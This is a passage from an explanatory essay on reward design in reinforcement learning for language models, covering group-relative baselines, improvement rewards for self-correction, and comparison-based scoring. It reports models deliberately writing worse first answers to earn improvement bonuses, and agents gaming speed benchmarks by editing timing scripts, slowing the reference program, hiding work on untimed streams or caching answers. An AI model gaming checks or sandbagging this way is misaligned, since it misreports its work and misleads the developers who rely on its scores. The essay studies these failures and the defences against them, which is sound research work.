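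*From Absolute to Relative* (2026) describes another problem, caused by rewards without fixed limits. If a reward model mistakenly gives answer 4 in the example a score of 21, the group's mean rises to 5.5 and answer 1 gets a negative advantage even though it is correct. When the mean is only subtracted, such errors in other answers' scores only add noise. Dividing by the standard deviation can also introduce bias, because the standard deviation depends on the answer's own reward.

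Some variants, such as Dr. GRPO, leave out the division. Hugging Face also describes a method that divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which reduces the differences in weight between prompts. But dividing can help, as it did in the maze experiments described below.

### Baselines that depend on the answer

The proof fails if b differs between answers. Suppose a critic reads each answer and predicts its reward, and the program subtracts that prediction from the actual reward. Answer A has a reward of 1 and a prediction of 0.9, while answer B has a reward of 0.5 and a prediction of 0. Their advantages are 0.1 and 0.5, so training favours B, the worse answer. Switching from A to B lowers the reward by 0.5 and the baseline by 0.9, which meets the exploitation condition. A stop-gradient on the prediction doesn't help, because the predictions still differ.

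The proof also assumes that the model being trained generated the answers. Often a slightly older copy generated them, or the software that generates text computes slightly different probabilities than the training software does. Developers correct for this by multiplying each update by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. Extreme ratios make training unstable, so developers usually cap them. Han and Hu show that with capped ratios, adding the same constant to every reward can change the average update.

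Subtracting the group mean removes the bias if each answer has a single ratio, but some bias generally remains if every token (a word or part of a word) has its own capped ratio. Han and Hu remove the remaining bias by also subtracting from each token's weighted gradient its average over all the tokens that could have appeared at that position.

### Prompts that are hard or easy

If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, studied the remaining groups, which contain both passing and failing answers. On prompts the model usually fails, the mean reward in these groups tends to be too high, so correct answers get too little credit. On prompts it usually passes, the mean tends to be too low, so wrong answers get too small a penalty.

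If the model solves a problem 10 percent of the time, a correct answer's true advantage is 0.9. In a mixed group of four, at least one of the four answers is correct, so a correct answer's estimated advantage is at most 0.75. The average success rate in such groups is about 29 percent.

Yang and colleagues calculated how often a mixed group of two to eight underestimates the advantage on hard prompts, assuming success rates are spread evenly. The probability is above 63 percent for success rates below one half, above 78 percent for those below one quarter, and 100 percent for those below one eighth. The corresponding overestimates on easy prompts are equally likely. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't remove the bias.

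This is consistent with the baseline theorem. When every answer in a group fails, each gets 0 instead of its true advantage of −0.1, but the errors average to zero over all groups. The bias affects how strongly the model learns from different prompts. It doesn't reward failure, because correct answers in a mixed group always have positive advantages and wrong ones negative. Yang and colleagues report that reweighting advantages by estimated difficulty improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks.

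### Several attempts at one problem

Baselines are harder to choose when a model can retry after a failure. In *Learning to Correct*, Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) trained models that are told after each attempt whether it passed, and a run succeeds if any attempt passes. One option is to give every attempt in a run the same advantage, based on whether the run succeeded. This is correct on average but noisy, because a wrong first attempt gets credit whenever the second succeeds.

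A natural alternative is to compare first attempts with first attempts and second attempts with second attempts. But this values first attempts too highly. If the attempts pass with probabilities p₁ and p₂, the chance of overall success is

p₁ + (1 − p₁)p₂

A small rise in p₁ raises the overall success rate by only 1 − p₂ times as much, because the second attempt would have succeeded after some of the first-attempt failures anyway. The naive method gives first attempts a weight of 1. Suppose p₁ is 0.5 and p₂ is 0.8, so the model succeeds 90 percent of the time. The naive method rewards a change to 0.6 and 0.7, even though this lowers overall success to 88 percent.

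With two attempts, Ildiz and colleagues' method, CAL-GRPO, multiplies the first attempt's advantage by 1 − p̂₂, where p̂₂ is the second attempt's success rate in the current group. The second attempt's weight stays at 1. With more attempts, each attempt's weight is the estimated chance that all later attempts fail. They proved that a leave-one-out version gives the correct average update if an attempt's outcome doesn't depend on what earlier attempts contained, which is a strong assumption for a model meant to learn from its mistakes.

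Ildiz and colleagues tested CAL-GRPO on competition mathematics and mazes, using a 4-billion-parameter model that was allowed two or four attempts per problem. CAL-GRPO achieved the highest overall success, and the naive method needed the fewest attempts. When two attempts were allowed, CAL-GRPO's lead came mainly from better second attempts. On a synthetic path-finding task, the naive method did worse even than giving every attempt the same advantage. Most of these results come from single training runs, though the researchers repeated two of the maze experiments five times. All three methods learned faster on mazes when the researchers divided by the standard deviation, a step their proof doesn't cover.

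### When the advantage becomes the reward

So far, advantages have only weighted updates. Suppose a designer instead pays the advantage out as a reward and trains or selects models to collect as much of it as possible. If the baseline is exactly the model's current expected reward, the expected payment is

E[r − E[r]] = 0

for every policy. A model that solves 90 percent of problems and one that solves 10 percent both earn nothing on average. Lowering the baseline doesn't help, because the model's own results fall by the same amount. It can gain only if the baseline is out of date or wrong.

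Han and Hu show that a new policy's expected advantage, measured against an older policy's baseline, is approximately its improvement over the older policy. Suppose a model's success rate is 60 percent in one round, 20 percent in the next and 60 percent again in the third, and each round's baseline is the previous round's rate. The model's expected advantage is -0.4 in the second round and 0.4 in the third, so it gains nothing overall. But a designer who keeps whichever model has the largest advantage in the third round would choose this model over one that succeeded 60 percent of the time throughout, because the steady model's advantage is 0.

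An agent rewarded with its advantage could also increase its reward without becoming more capable, by seeking out situations whose value the critic underestimates. In ordinary policy-gradient training, however, an outdated or mistaken baseline only adds noise to the gradient estimate, provided the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer.

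## Can a model earn an improvement reward by starting badly?

If a model is rewarded for how much its second answer to a question improves on its first, it can earn more by answering badly the first time. Three research groups have seen models do this during training. The risk depends mainly on whether training also rewards the first answer for the improvement.

### Teaching a model to correct itself

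Developers use improvement rewards to teach self-correction, which language models tend to do poorly. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) studied self-correction in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. After the model's first attempt, they told it that the solution might contain an error and asked it to correct any it found. They used the same wording every time, whether the first attempt was right or wrong, so the model had to judge for itself.

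Before training, the model solved 52.6 percent of the problems on the first attempt and 41.4 percent on the second. It corrected a wrong answer on 4.6 percent of problems and changed a right answer to a wrong one on 15.8 percent.

Training the model to imitate successful corrections helped little. In one version, its second attempts were still right only 41.2 percent of the time. The best version was right 52.4 percent of the time on the first attempt and 54.2 percent on the second. During training, that model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting the new ones it was making.

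Ordinary reinforcement learning had a different problem. The model learned to leave its first answer alone, so both attempts improved but the gap between them didn't grow. Kumar and colleagues point out that a model can do equally well on its training problems by learning to fix its mistakes or by giving its best answer at once and repeating it. Only learning to fix mistakes helps on new problems where its first answer is wrong.

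### SCoRe's two stages

Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second attempt, so the model learns to revise its first. A KL penalty keeps first attempts close to the base model's, with a weight of 0.1, ten times that of the ordinary KL penalty.

The second stage rewards both attempts. Let r1 and r2 be 1 if the first and second attempts are right and 0 if they are wrong. The first attempt earns r1, and the second earns r2 plus a bonus of

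α(r2 − r1)

with α set to 10. Kumar and colleagues also trained versions that each left out part of the method:

| Training | First attempt right | Second attempt right |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0% | 62.6% |
| SCoRe without the first stage | 59.2% | 61.4% |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8% | 59.4% |

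First attempts were equally accurate with and without the bonus, so there is no sign that the model sacrificed them to earn it. The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 points, or nine of the 500 test problems. On HumanEval, a programming test, SCoRe raised second-attempt accuracy from 56.7 to 64.6 percent. First-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7 to 52.4 percent, a difference of only two of the 164 problems.

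### Which attempt gets the bonus

With α = 10, an exchange that goes from wrong to right earns far more in total than one that is right throughout:

| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward for the first | Reward for the second | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model trained to maximise the sum would do best by failing first and then succeeding. SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt only with its own reward. The first attempt earns 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so training makes deliberate failures less likely.

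r1 is already fixed when the model writes its second attempt. A right second attempt earns 11 more than a wrong one, whether the first attempt was right (1 instead of −10) or wrong (11 instead of 0). Subtracting r1 therefore has no effect on the average update, like the policy-gradient baselines of the previous section. On average, the bonus has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11, which gives second attempts more influence on the weights than first attempts or the KL penalty.

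Kumar and colleagues also tried crediting the first attempt with 80 percent of the second attempt's reward, using α = 1. The first attempt's credit was then

r1 + 0.8(r2 + r2 − r1) = 0.2r1 + 1.6r2

Under this formula, a right first attempt still adds to the credit, so failing on purpose lowers it. The model didn't learn to fail on purpose, and it went back to leaving its answers unchanged. With α = 10, the credit would have been 8.8r2 − 7r1. The first attempt would then have earned 8.8 if it was wrong and the second was right, but only 1.8 if both were right.

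The KL penalty on the first attempt also limits the exploit, because a model can't start giving bad first answers without moving away from the base model. But SCoRe applies the strong penalty only in the first stage, when there is no bonus to exploit. Kumar and colleagues introduced the strong penalty to stop the two attempts from becoming near copies of each other. In the second stage only the weaker penalty remains, so the protection comes mostly from how SCoRe assigns credit.

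That protection has two gaps. The same weights produce both attempts, so training the second can change the first as a side effect. Kumar and colleagues also kept the version of each model with the highest training reward. If that reward included the bonus, the choice could favour versions with worse first attempts, though the results on MATH show no sign of this.

### When both answers share the credit

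In *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried SCoRe on models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters that write Python programs. Training collapsed and the reward fell to zero, which they trace to the strong KL penalty. When their main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, got the second answer wrong, that answer was nearly identical to the first in 93 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for Gemini. The penalty that held the first answer in place therefore held the second in place too. Training with the penalty no longer collapsed once the researchers had taught the small model to change its answers.

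Their own method, CoCoS, drops the strong penalty and gives both answers credit for a single reward:

R = γr1 + (r2 − r1) = r2 − (1 − γ)r1

γ sets how much of the first answer's reward, r1, the model gets back. With γ = 0, the reward is the second answer's reward minus the first's, r2 − r1. Cho and colleagues report that training then often increased the difference by lowering r1. With γ = 1, only the second answer counts, and the model didn't learn to correct itself because its two answers became too similar. Cho and colleagues chose γ = 0.5.

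Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *MM-ReCoder*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a program that reproduces a chart from a picture of it. The model sees the chart that its first program draws, or an error message if the program fails, and then writes a second program. In one experiment, the reward was the second program's score, from 0 to 1, plus a bonus of 0.1 if that score was higher than the first program's. Training used this total as the reward for both programs.

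With a bonus for improvement, the model learned to write worse first programs, which left more room for the second to improve. Only 64.5 percent of first programs ran, compared with 91.8 percent in training without the bonus, and their average score was 66.7 out of 100 instead of 81.8. The second program improved on the first for 87.5 percent of charts, up from 3.4 percent.

Second programs scored 84.3 on average, compared with 83.9 without the bonus, so a developer who looked only at the final charts would have seen nothing wrong. Under the exploitation condition, the model gave up almost nothing to win the bonus, because the first program's score didn't otherwise count.

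Honest improvement was much harder. Before reinforcement learning, this model's revisions made working charts slightly worse on average. Like the reward in the bicycle experiment, the bonus also included no penalty for getting worse. It was the same size for small and large improvements, so a slightly flawed first program would have been enough to earn it. But writing a very bad one was probably the most reliable way to ensure that the second was better.

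### Half pay for the first answer

The CoCoS reward at γ = 0.5 appears to invite the same behaviour. If each answer is simply right or wrong, the formula R = r2 − 0.5r1 gives:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward at γ = 0 | Reward at γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1 | −0.5 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

Going from wrong to right still earns twice as much as being right both times. Yet Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with γ = 0.5, got 45.0 percent of its first answers and 54.2 percent of its second answers right on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. By the formula, these results earn an average reward of 0.542 − 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.317. If the model had failed every first answer on purpose and done equally well on its second answers, it would have earned 0.542.

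Starting with a wrong answer raises the reward only if the model can then correct it. Cho and colleagues report that the model corrected a wrong first answer on 11.0 percent of problems and spoiled a right one on 1.8 percent, which means it kept 96 percent of its right answers and fixed 20 percent of its wrong ones. At γ = 0.5, the average reward was 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 after a right first answer and 0.20 after a wrong one. Right first answers therefore earned more on average, even though the highest single reward came from correcting a wrong one.

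At γ = 0, the same rates give −0.04 for a right first answer and 0.20 for a wrong one, so training would favour failure. This fits what Cho and colleagues saw. In general, starting badly pays on average when

(share of right answers kept) − (share of wrong answers fixed) < 1 − γ

For this model the left side is 0.76, well above the limit of 0.5. A model that is better at correcting itself has a stronger incentive to start badly. One that kept every right answer and fixed 60 percent of its wrong ones would have a left side of 0.4, and would earn 0.6 for a wrong first answer compared with 0.5 for a right one. A setting that is safe early in training may therefore become unsafe as the model improves.

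These rates are averages over different problems, and the model's wrong answers come mostly from hard ones. A deliberate mistake on an easy problem would be easier to fix than the average suggests. Training also rewarded the share of tests passed, so a model could gain by failing only some of them. But when Cho and colleagues trained with all-or-nothing rewards, first-answer accuracy was again 45.0 percent.

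The model scored only 9.0 percent just before reinforcement learning because Cho and colleagues had fine-tuned it on another set of programs, which left it poor at these exercises. The original model had scored 43.8 percent when its prompt included three worked examples, so most of the large gain during reinforcement learning probably recovered an ability the model already had. The results show no sign that the model failed deliberately, but they also don't show that training made its first answers much better than the original model's.

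### Self-Disagreement and its checks

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to defend right answers against bad objections and to give up wrong answers when an objection is correct. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer in a separate conversation, then judges the objection and gives a final answer. Training covers the two answering steps but not the objection, so the model gets no reward for making its objections easier to dismiss.

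The method raised Qwen3-8B's average final-answer accuracy on nine benchmarks from 50.0 to 55.9 percent. When the model's answer was right and the objection was wrong, it kept its answer 88.9 percent of the time, up from 53.3 percent. But when its answer was wrong and the objection was right, it ended with the right answer 53.3 percent of the time, down from 84.1 percent.

Abbasloo and Cheng recognise that rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer gives it a reason to make its first answer flawed. They report seeing this exploit in their own code, though their appendix on reward hacking gives no figures for it.

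The final reward gives 1 for a right first answer, 1 for a right final answer and 0.4 for judging the objection correctly. If the first answer and the objection were both wrong, a right final answer earns 2 instead of 1. A model that is right both times and judges the objection correctly therefore earns 2.4 (1 + 1 + 0.4). A model that starts wrong, rejects a wrong objection and finds the right answer also earns 2.4 (2 + 0.4). A model that starts wrong and correctly accepts the right answer from the objection earns only 1.4. Starting badly can therefore at best equal the reward for being right throughout. It is also risky, because Qwen3-8B found the right answer in only 4.3 percent of cases where its first answer and the objection were both wrong.

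Abbasloo and Cheng also tested a version that gave a reward of 0.5 for a right first answer and added 0.3 when the model corrected itself without help from the objection. An unaided correction could earn 2.7, compared with 1.9 for being right both times. First answers were right 70.6 percent of the time in this version and 71.0 percent with the final reward, a difference of one question in 327. Each figure comes from a single training run. Training evidently doesn't always produce an exploit that would increase the reward if it succeeded, perhaps in this case because unaided corrections were so rare.

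They made three checks for reward hacking:

- **First-answer accuracy.** It didn't fall during training. Averaged over the nine benchmarks, it rose from 53.3 to 55.6 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0 to 36.9 percent for Gemma-2 9B.
- **Copying.** A model could also earn the reward by adopting whatever answer the objection proposed. The final answer matched the objection's 69.3 percent of the time when training paid only for the first answer, but about 39 to 42 percent when it also paid for judging the objection.
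- **Malformed answers.** In Self-Disagreement training, fewer than 2 percent of first or final answers were unreadable, so the model wasn't gaining by breaking the answer format.

First-answer accuracy rose during training, but it might have risen further without the reward for corrections, so Abbasloo and Cheng don't count the rise as evidence for their method. A better comparison is with models they trained only to answer correctly the first time, which reached 54.1 percent for Qwen3-8B and 37.0 percent for Gemma-2 9B. Self-Disagreement matched or beat these figures, so any loss of first-answer accuracy was too small to show in the averages. They note that a model that wrongly refuses good objections would pass all three checks, so their reward penalises such refusals directly.

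They also retrained both models with SCoRe, using α = 10 and crediting each attempt only with its own reward. First-answer accuracy reached 55.3 percent for Qwen3-8B, which again suggests that this way of assigning credit prevents the exploit. For Gemma-2 9B it reached 32.9 percent, about four points below the other trained models. The lower score isn't clear evidence of deliberate failure, because results varied widely between the three training runs and SCoRe rewards first answers in only half of its training.

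### Comparing the repairs

One fix is to train the model only on its second answers. The model writes one first answer, then several second answers that all follow it, and training compares those second answers. The first answer gets no credit, so the model can't learn to make it worse to earn a reward. If the reward is r2 − r1, the first score, r1, is the same for every second answer in the group, so it cancels when training subtracts the group's average.

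A second repair pays for the first answer as well. How much it must pay depends on the bonus. If both answers share the credit for r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1), the total is

(1 + α)r2 + (1 − α)r1

Rewarding the first answer in full therefore removes the penalty for getting it right only if α is at most 1. At SCoRe's α = 10, the first answer's reward would still have a weight of −9.

A third repair is to reward only the final answer. This removes the difference that a model could inflate by starting badly, but it also leaves the model no direct reason to learn correction. Kumar and colleagues, Cho and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all found that their models hardly changed their first answers under this kind of reward.

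Tang and colleagues compared versions of all three on the chart task:

| Training | First program's score | Second program's score | Charts improved | Second program repeats the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% | 46.9% |
| Final score plus bonus of 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| Same, plus half the first score | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% | 55.6% |
| Shared, untrained first program | 79.8 | 82.6 | 14.4% | 16.8% |
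| Shared first program, then final score only | 83.7 | 86.0 | 12.1% | 21.6% |

Adding half the first score to the reward stopped the deliberate failures, but the model also stopped correcting itself. Starting slightly worse could still increase the total reward, since lowering the first score by 0.05 would lose 0.025 and could earn the 0.1 bonus. But only 2.2 percent of charts improved, so the model evidently didn't learn to do this.

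Sharing an untrained first program produced the most genuine correction, but both programs scored lower than when they were trained on the final score alone. Tang and colleagues got the best final scores by using this setup as a first stage and then training both programs on the final score, without an improvement bonus in either stage. When they added the bonus and half reward to the second stage, the second program repeated the first 81.1 percent of the time.

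How the first answers are produced also matters. Tang and colleagues sample them from the current model, so the mistakes change as the model does. Cho and colleagues tested a version that used first answers collected in advance. On MBPP, its second answers were less accurate than those of CoCoS for all three models they tried. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy was 48.6 percent, compared with 54.2 percent for CoCoS. This fits Kumar and colleagues' finding that training on a fixed set of mistakes doesn't help much with correcting new ones.

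### Paying for useful thoughts

An improvement reward can also compare two predictions. Language models first learn by predicting the next token in ordinary text. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, add a step in which the model writes a short thought before it predicts. The thought's reward is

r = log p(next token, given the text and the thought) − log p̄(next token, given the text alone)

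Here p is the current model's probability for the token that actually comes next, and p̄ is the probability from a "no-think" copy that doesn't see the thought. If the copy gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the model gives it 0.4 after thinking, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. If the copy's probability dropped to 0.1 while the model's stayed at 0.4, the reward would double to about 1.39, even though the model's prediction was no better.

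The copy is a lagged average of the model's own earlier weights. It starts out identical to the model, and after each update training replaces its weights with

0.999 × (the copy's weights) + 0.001 × (the model's current weights)

After a sudden change in the model, the copy takes about 700 updates to move halfway to the new weights. If the model became worse at predicting without first generating a thought, the subtracted term would fall only slowly. But the lag only delays the fall, because a lasting decline eventually reaches the copy.

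Hatamizadeh and colleagues say they chose the lag partly to reduce reward hacking. They think a frozen copy would fall too far behind the improving model to be a useful comparison, while a copy with no lag would push the reward toward zero and "invite degenerate strategies", which they don't specify.

Their formulas also protect the subtracted term in a way that doesn't depend on the lag. For each piece of text, the model writes several thoughts, and training compares each thought's reward with the group's average. The copy's no-think prediction is the same for every thought in the group, so it cancels, and thoughts earn no extra credit when the copy gets worse. Suppose two thoughts lead to log-probabilities of −1 and −2, and the copy's is −3. The rewards are 2 and 1, which are 0.5 above and 0.5 below their average. If the copy's log-probability fell to −5, the rewards would be 4 and 3, still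 0.5 above and 0.5 below their average.

Training also puts a stop-gradient on the reward, which blocks the direct push through shared weights.

The lag could still matter if someone uses the average reward to measure how much thinking helps. If the model has improved for other reasons since the copy's weights were current, even a useless thought may earn a positive reward.

In the main experiments, RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0, while ordinary training on the same text raised it to 30.9. After identical further training, the scores were 42.5 with RLP and 39.9 with ordinary training. Because these tests measure the model's own answers, a worse no-think copy can't explain the gain. But the experiments don't vary the lag, so they don't test whether it prevents reward hacking. If the training code follows the published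 formulas, changing only the lag shouldn't affect what the model learns.

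## What happens when a rival or a reference can be made worse?

An agent scored by comparison can gain by making whatever it is compared against worse. Agents scored on the speed of the programs they write have occasionally slowed down the program they are timed against, though they more often make their own program look faster than it is. The evidence on people and firms is older and stronger. Workers sabotage each other when they are paid by rank, and chemical plants paid to destroy waste gas have produced more of it.

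### Slowing the reference program

An agent that writes fast programs is usually scored by its speed-up over a reference program. In an example from *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, an agent had to make a matrix multiplication program four times as fast. It read the script that measured performance, cut the number of timing runs from 10 to 2 and added 50 milliseconds to the reference program's time. It made only a superficial change to the program itself. The script reported a speed-up of 5.1×, of which 4.7× came from the changes to the script. The example is a reconstruction of behaviour that recurred across runs, not the log of a single run.

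Fewer timing runs mainly make a result noisier, so the extra 50 milliseconds probably caused most of the increase in the speed-up. A fixed delay inflates the speed-up most when the reference is fast. Adding 50 milliseconds to a reference that takes 13.5 milliseconds multiplies the speed-up by 4.7, while adding it to one that takes 10 seconds raises the speed-up by half a percent.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* does not report tampering with a reference time separately from other tampering. The 13 models it tested, released in 2024 and 2025, used an exploit in 6.5 percent of runs on average, and 19 percent of those exploits were tampering of some kind. Tampering of any kind therefore occurred in a little over 1 percent of runs, and tampering with a reference time in fewer. Exploits overall were more common on tasks about program speed, where OpenAI's o3 used one in 14.5 percent of runs and DeepSeek-R1-Zero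 in 15.8 percent.

An agent can also slow the reference. Zhong, Segal and colleagues studied this in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026), using KernelBench, a set of tasks in which models write kernels, small programs for graphics processors. They told agents to get a high score without doing the task. One agent that could read the scoring code found the reference program in the computer's memory and altered it to do useless matrix multiplications before each timed run. The scoring code then reported a speed-up of 93,862×.

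Agents used this trick twice when they could read the scoring code and never in 49 attempts on the same task when they couldn't, although the speed-up formula would have been enough to suggest the idea. Zero in 49 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 percent.

A subtler version may be more common. In *CUDA Agent*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write kernels, 97 percent of which ran faster than the output of an automatic compiler. Zhong and colleagues report that at least nine out of ten of the published kernels sampled from the easiest level switch on a faster, less precise number format while they run and switch it off when they finish, so the reference, which runs next, can't use it. Dai and colleagues had used file permissions to stop the model from editing the timing scripts, but this trick changes a setting in the running program instead.

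It isn't clear how much this slowed the reference. PyTorch, the software library that runs it, normally leaves this format off for matrix multiplication. If the format was already off, switching it off changed nothing, and the kernel gained only from its own lower precision.

### Hiding one's own running time

A speed-up contains both kinds of subtracted term. The reference's speed is a comparison baseline, and the program's own running time is a penalty. Most of the recorded cheating lowers the measured time without changing the real time, which is similar to the mopping robot covering its sensor.

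*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to write graphics processor programs, with their speed-up as the reward. A graphics processor can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. The model learned to put work on other streams, which weren't timed. Of 250 programs, 82 did this, and the overall speed-up was falsely measured at 18×. With a corrected timer and other safeguards, the average speed-up was 3.12× and the median 1.42×.

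Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, rejected 589 kernels for reward hacking, 14.5 percent of all those that their agents submitted. Four exploits made up most of them:

| Exploit | Kernels | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than the task requires | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to a stream that the timer doesn't record | 100 | 2.5% |
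| Storing a correct answer and returning it during the timed runs | 67 | 1.6% |

The first of these exploits does easier work than the task requires, and the other three understate the time taken. None of the exploits that Lin and colleagues list slows the reference. But they timed the reference separately, where the agents couldn't affect it, so we can't tell from their figures how often agents would have slowed it if they could.

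*CUDA-L1* is a better test, because Li and colleagues ran the reference and the new program together in every round of timing. They don't list slowing the reference among the exploits either, but their list may be incomplete, since outside users had to point out one of the exploits. In that exploit, a program returned an object that did its calculation only when the scoring code checked the answer, after the timer had stopped.

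The same pattern appears when agents speed up larger pieces of software. The most common hack in *PerfAgent* (2026) was storing results inside the timing loop. GSO is a benchmark that compares agents' improvements with those of human experts. Up to 30 percent of a model's attempts on it were reward hacks of some kind, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*.

Access probably explains much of the difference. The agent's own program has to run while the clock is running, so any trick inside it can take effect. To slow the reference, the agent has to reach a different program. Faking an 18× speedup this way also makes the reference run for 18 times as long, which may exceed a time limit or attract attention, whereas hiding the agent's own work makes the test look quick.

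### Protecting the reference time

The most direct fix is to keep the reference where the agent's program can't affect it. Zhong and colleagues had one agent attack KernelBench's scoring code and a second agent patch each hole. One patch runs the reference and the submitted program in separate processes, so neither can alter the other's memory. On the task they used for testing, the full set of patches cut the success rate of attacks based on published exploits from 62 percent to zero. But the final patches also rejected every legitimate kernel until a further edit relaxed two of the patches.

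*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) also runs its timer in a separate process. In *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness*, Tam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) reject any kernel that contains prohibited code patterns.

Lin and colleagues go further and time the reference separately, so that the process running the agent's kernel receives only the finished numbers. But this loses some of the benefit of a comparison. Because Li and colleagues found that the same program's running time varied considerably between measurements, they ran both programs in every round, in random order, so that a slow spell on the machine would affect both. A reference time recorded in advance can't correct for such a spell. Lin and colleagues compensate by locking the processor's clock speed and clearing one of its memory caches before each timed run.

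*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested protection of this kind more broadly. Its measures included moving the scoring outside the agent's reach, hiding files the agent didn't need and checking intermediate steps. Together they reduced the share of runs with exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent. Agents completed 82.8 percent of tasks with the measures and 83.2 percent without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

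### Scores set against a hardware limit

Another approach compares a program with the fastest time the hardware allows, which no program can change. Lin and colleagues calculate this limit from the number of arithmetic operations a task needs and the amount of data it has to move. They divide each by the processor's corresponding maximum rate to get two minimum times, and the larger is the limit.

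Their score still includes a baseline. If L is the limit, B the baseline's running time and T the new program's, the score is

(B − L) / ((T − L) + (B − L))

A program that only matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. Suppose the limit is 50 milliseconds and both the baseline and the new program take 100. If an agent could slow the baseline, its score would change as follows:

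| Baseline's time | Speed-up | Score with hardware limit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ms | 1× | 0.50 |
| 200 ms | 2× | 0.75 |
| 1,000 ms | 10× | 0.95 |

The limit therefore caps the gain from a slower baseline but doesn't remove it. Setting B in advance protects against it. A score such as L/T, which uses only the limit and the new program's time, has no baseline to slow, so this program would score 0.5 in every row.

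The limit also helps catch agents that hide their running time. Lin and colleagues inspect any result faster than the limit, since either the measurement or the calculated limit must be wrong. The limit is calculated only from the size of the data, so a program that exploits regularities in the data can sometimes beat it without cheating. And an agent that understates its time but still reports a time above the limit won't trigger an inspection. *CANN Bench* (2026), which also scores kernels against hardware limits, therefore keeps the measurement under the evaluator's control.

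### Sabotage under relative pay

Economists have studied the same incentive in workplaces. In *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, published in 1989, Edward Lazear modelled two workers who compete for a prize, such as a promotion. The one with the higher output wins, and each can work harder or sabotage the other. In a simple version of the model, a worker's output is

own effort − rival's sabotage + luck

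Suppose that effort e costs a worker e²/2 and sabotage s costs cs²/2, where c measures how hard sabotage is. Let D be the gap in pay between winner and loser, multiplied by how much one more unit of lead raises the chance of winning. Each worker increases both activities until one more unit costs as much as it gains, which gives

e = D and s = D/c

A larger prize leads to more effort and more sabotage. With c = 4 and D = 1, each worker puts in 1 unit of effort and loses 0.25 to sabotage, so output is 0.75. Subtracting the costs of both activities leaves 0.125. With D = 0.6, output falls to 0.45, but 0.225 is left after costs, the most this firm can achieve. If sabotage were impossible, the best choice would be D = 1. When sabotage is as easy as effort, with c = 1, sabotage cancels out effort and no prize is worth offering.

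Lazear argued that firms often pay more equally than differences in output would suggest because a smaller pay gap, though it reduces effort, also makes it less worthwhile for colleagues to harm each other. In the warehouse, reducing λ from 1 to 0.1 had the same effect on the sorting robot.

Sabotage at work is hard to observe, so Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Hans Matthews and John Schirm created an opportunity for it in *Tournaments and Office Politics*, an experiment published in 2010. Students spent half an hour preparing letters and addressing envelopes by hand, at $1 for each finished envelope. In some groups, the most productive student also won $25. In some groups, pay depended on how the students counted and rated each other's work.

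The prize made students work harder when they couldn't affect each other's results. When they could, those competing for the prize were more likely to mark each other down. They also did less work, apparently because they expected their rivals to undervalue it.

Spanish football provided a test outside the laboratory in 1995, when the league began to give three points for a win instead of two, while a draw still earned one. In *Sabotage in Tournaments*, Luis Garicano and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta compared league matches before and after the change, using the same teams' cup matches, where points don't count, as a control. Teams made more attempts to score but didn't score more goals, and their fouls and yellow cards each rose by roughly a tenth.

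### Carbon credits for waste gas

Chemical plants have exploited a baseline on a much larger scale. Under the Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, a plant could earn a tradable credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that it kept out of the air:

credits = baseline emissions − actual emissions

Destroying two of the gases cost far less than the credits were worth. A tonne of HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22, counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. A tonne of SF6, an insulating gas used in electrical equipment, counted as 23,900 tonnes.

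The baseline was the waste gas that the plant would have released without the project, and it depended on how much waste gas the plant produced. A plant could therefore earn more by producing more waste and then destroying it. Raising this baseline corresponds to slowing a reference program, because higher emissions, like longer running times, are worse.

Lambert Schneider examined the HFC-23 plants in *Perverse Incentives under the CDM* (2011). The CDM, or Clean Development Mechanism, was the part of the treaty that credited projects in developing countries. Using the plants' own monitoring data, Schneider found that they produced significantly less HFC-23 when they couldn't claim credits for it. The amount of HCFC-22 they made also seemed to depend mainly on the crediting rules.

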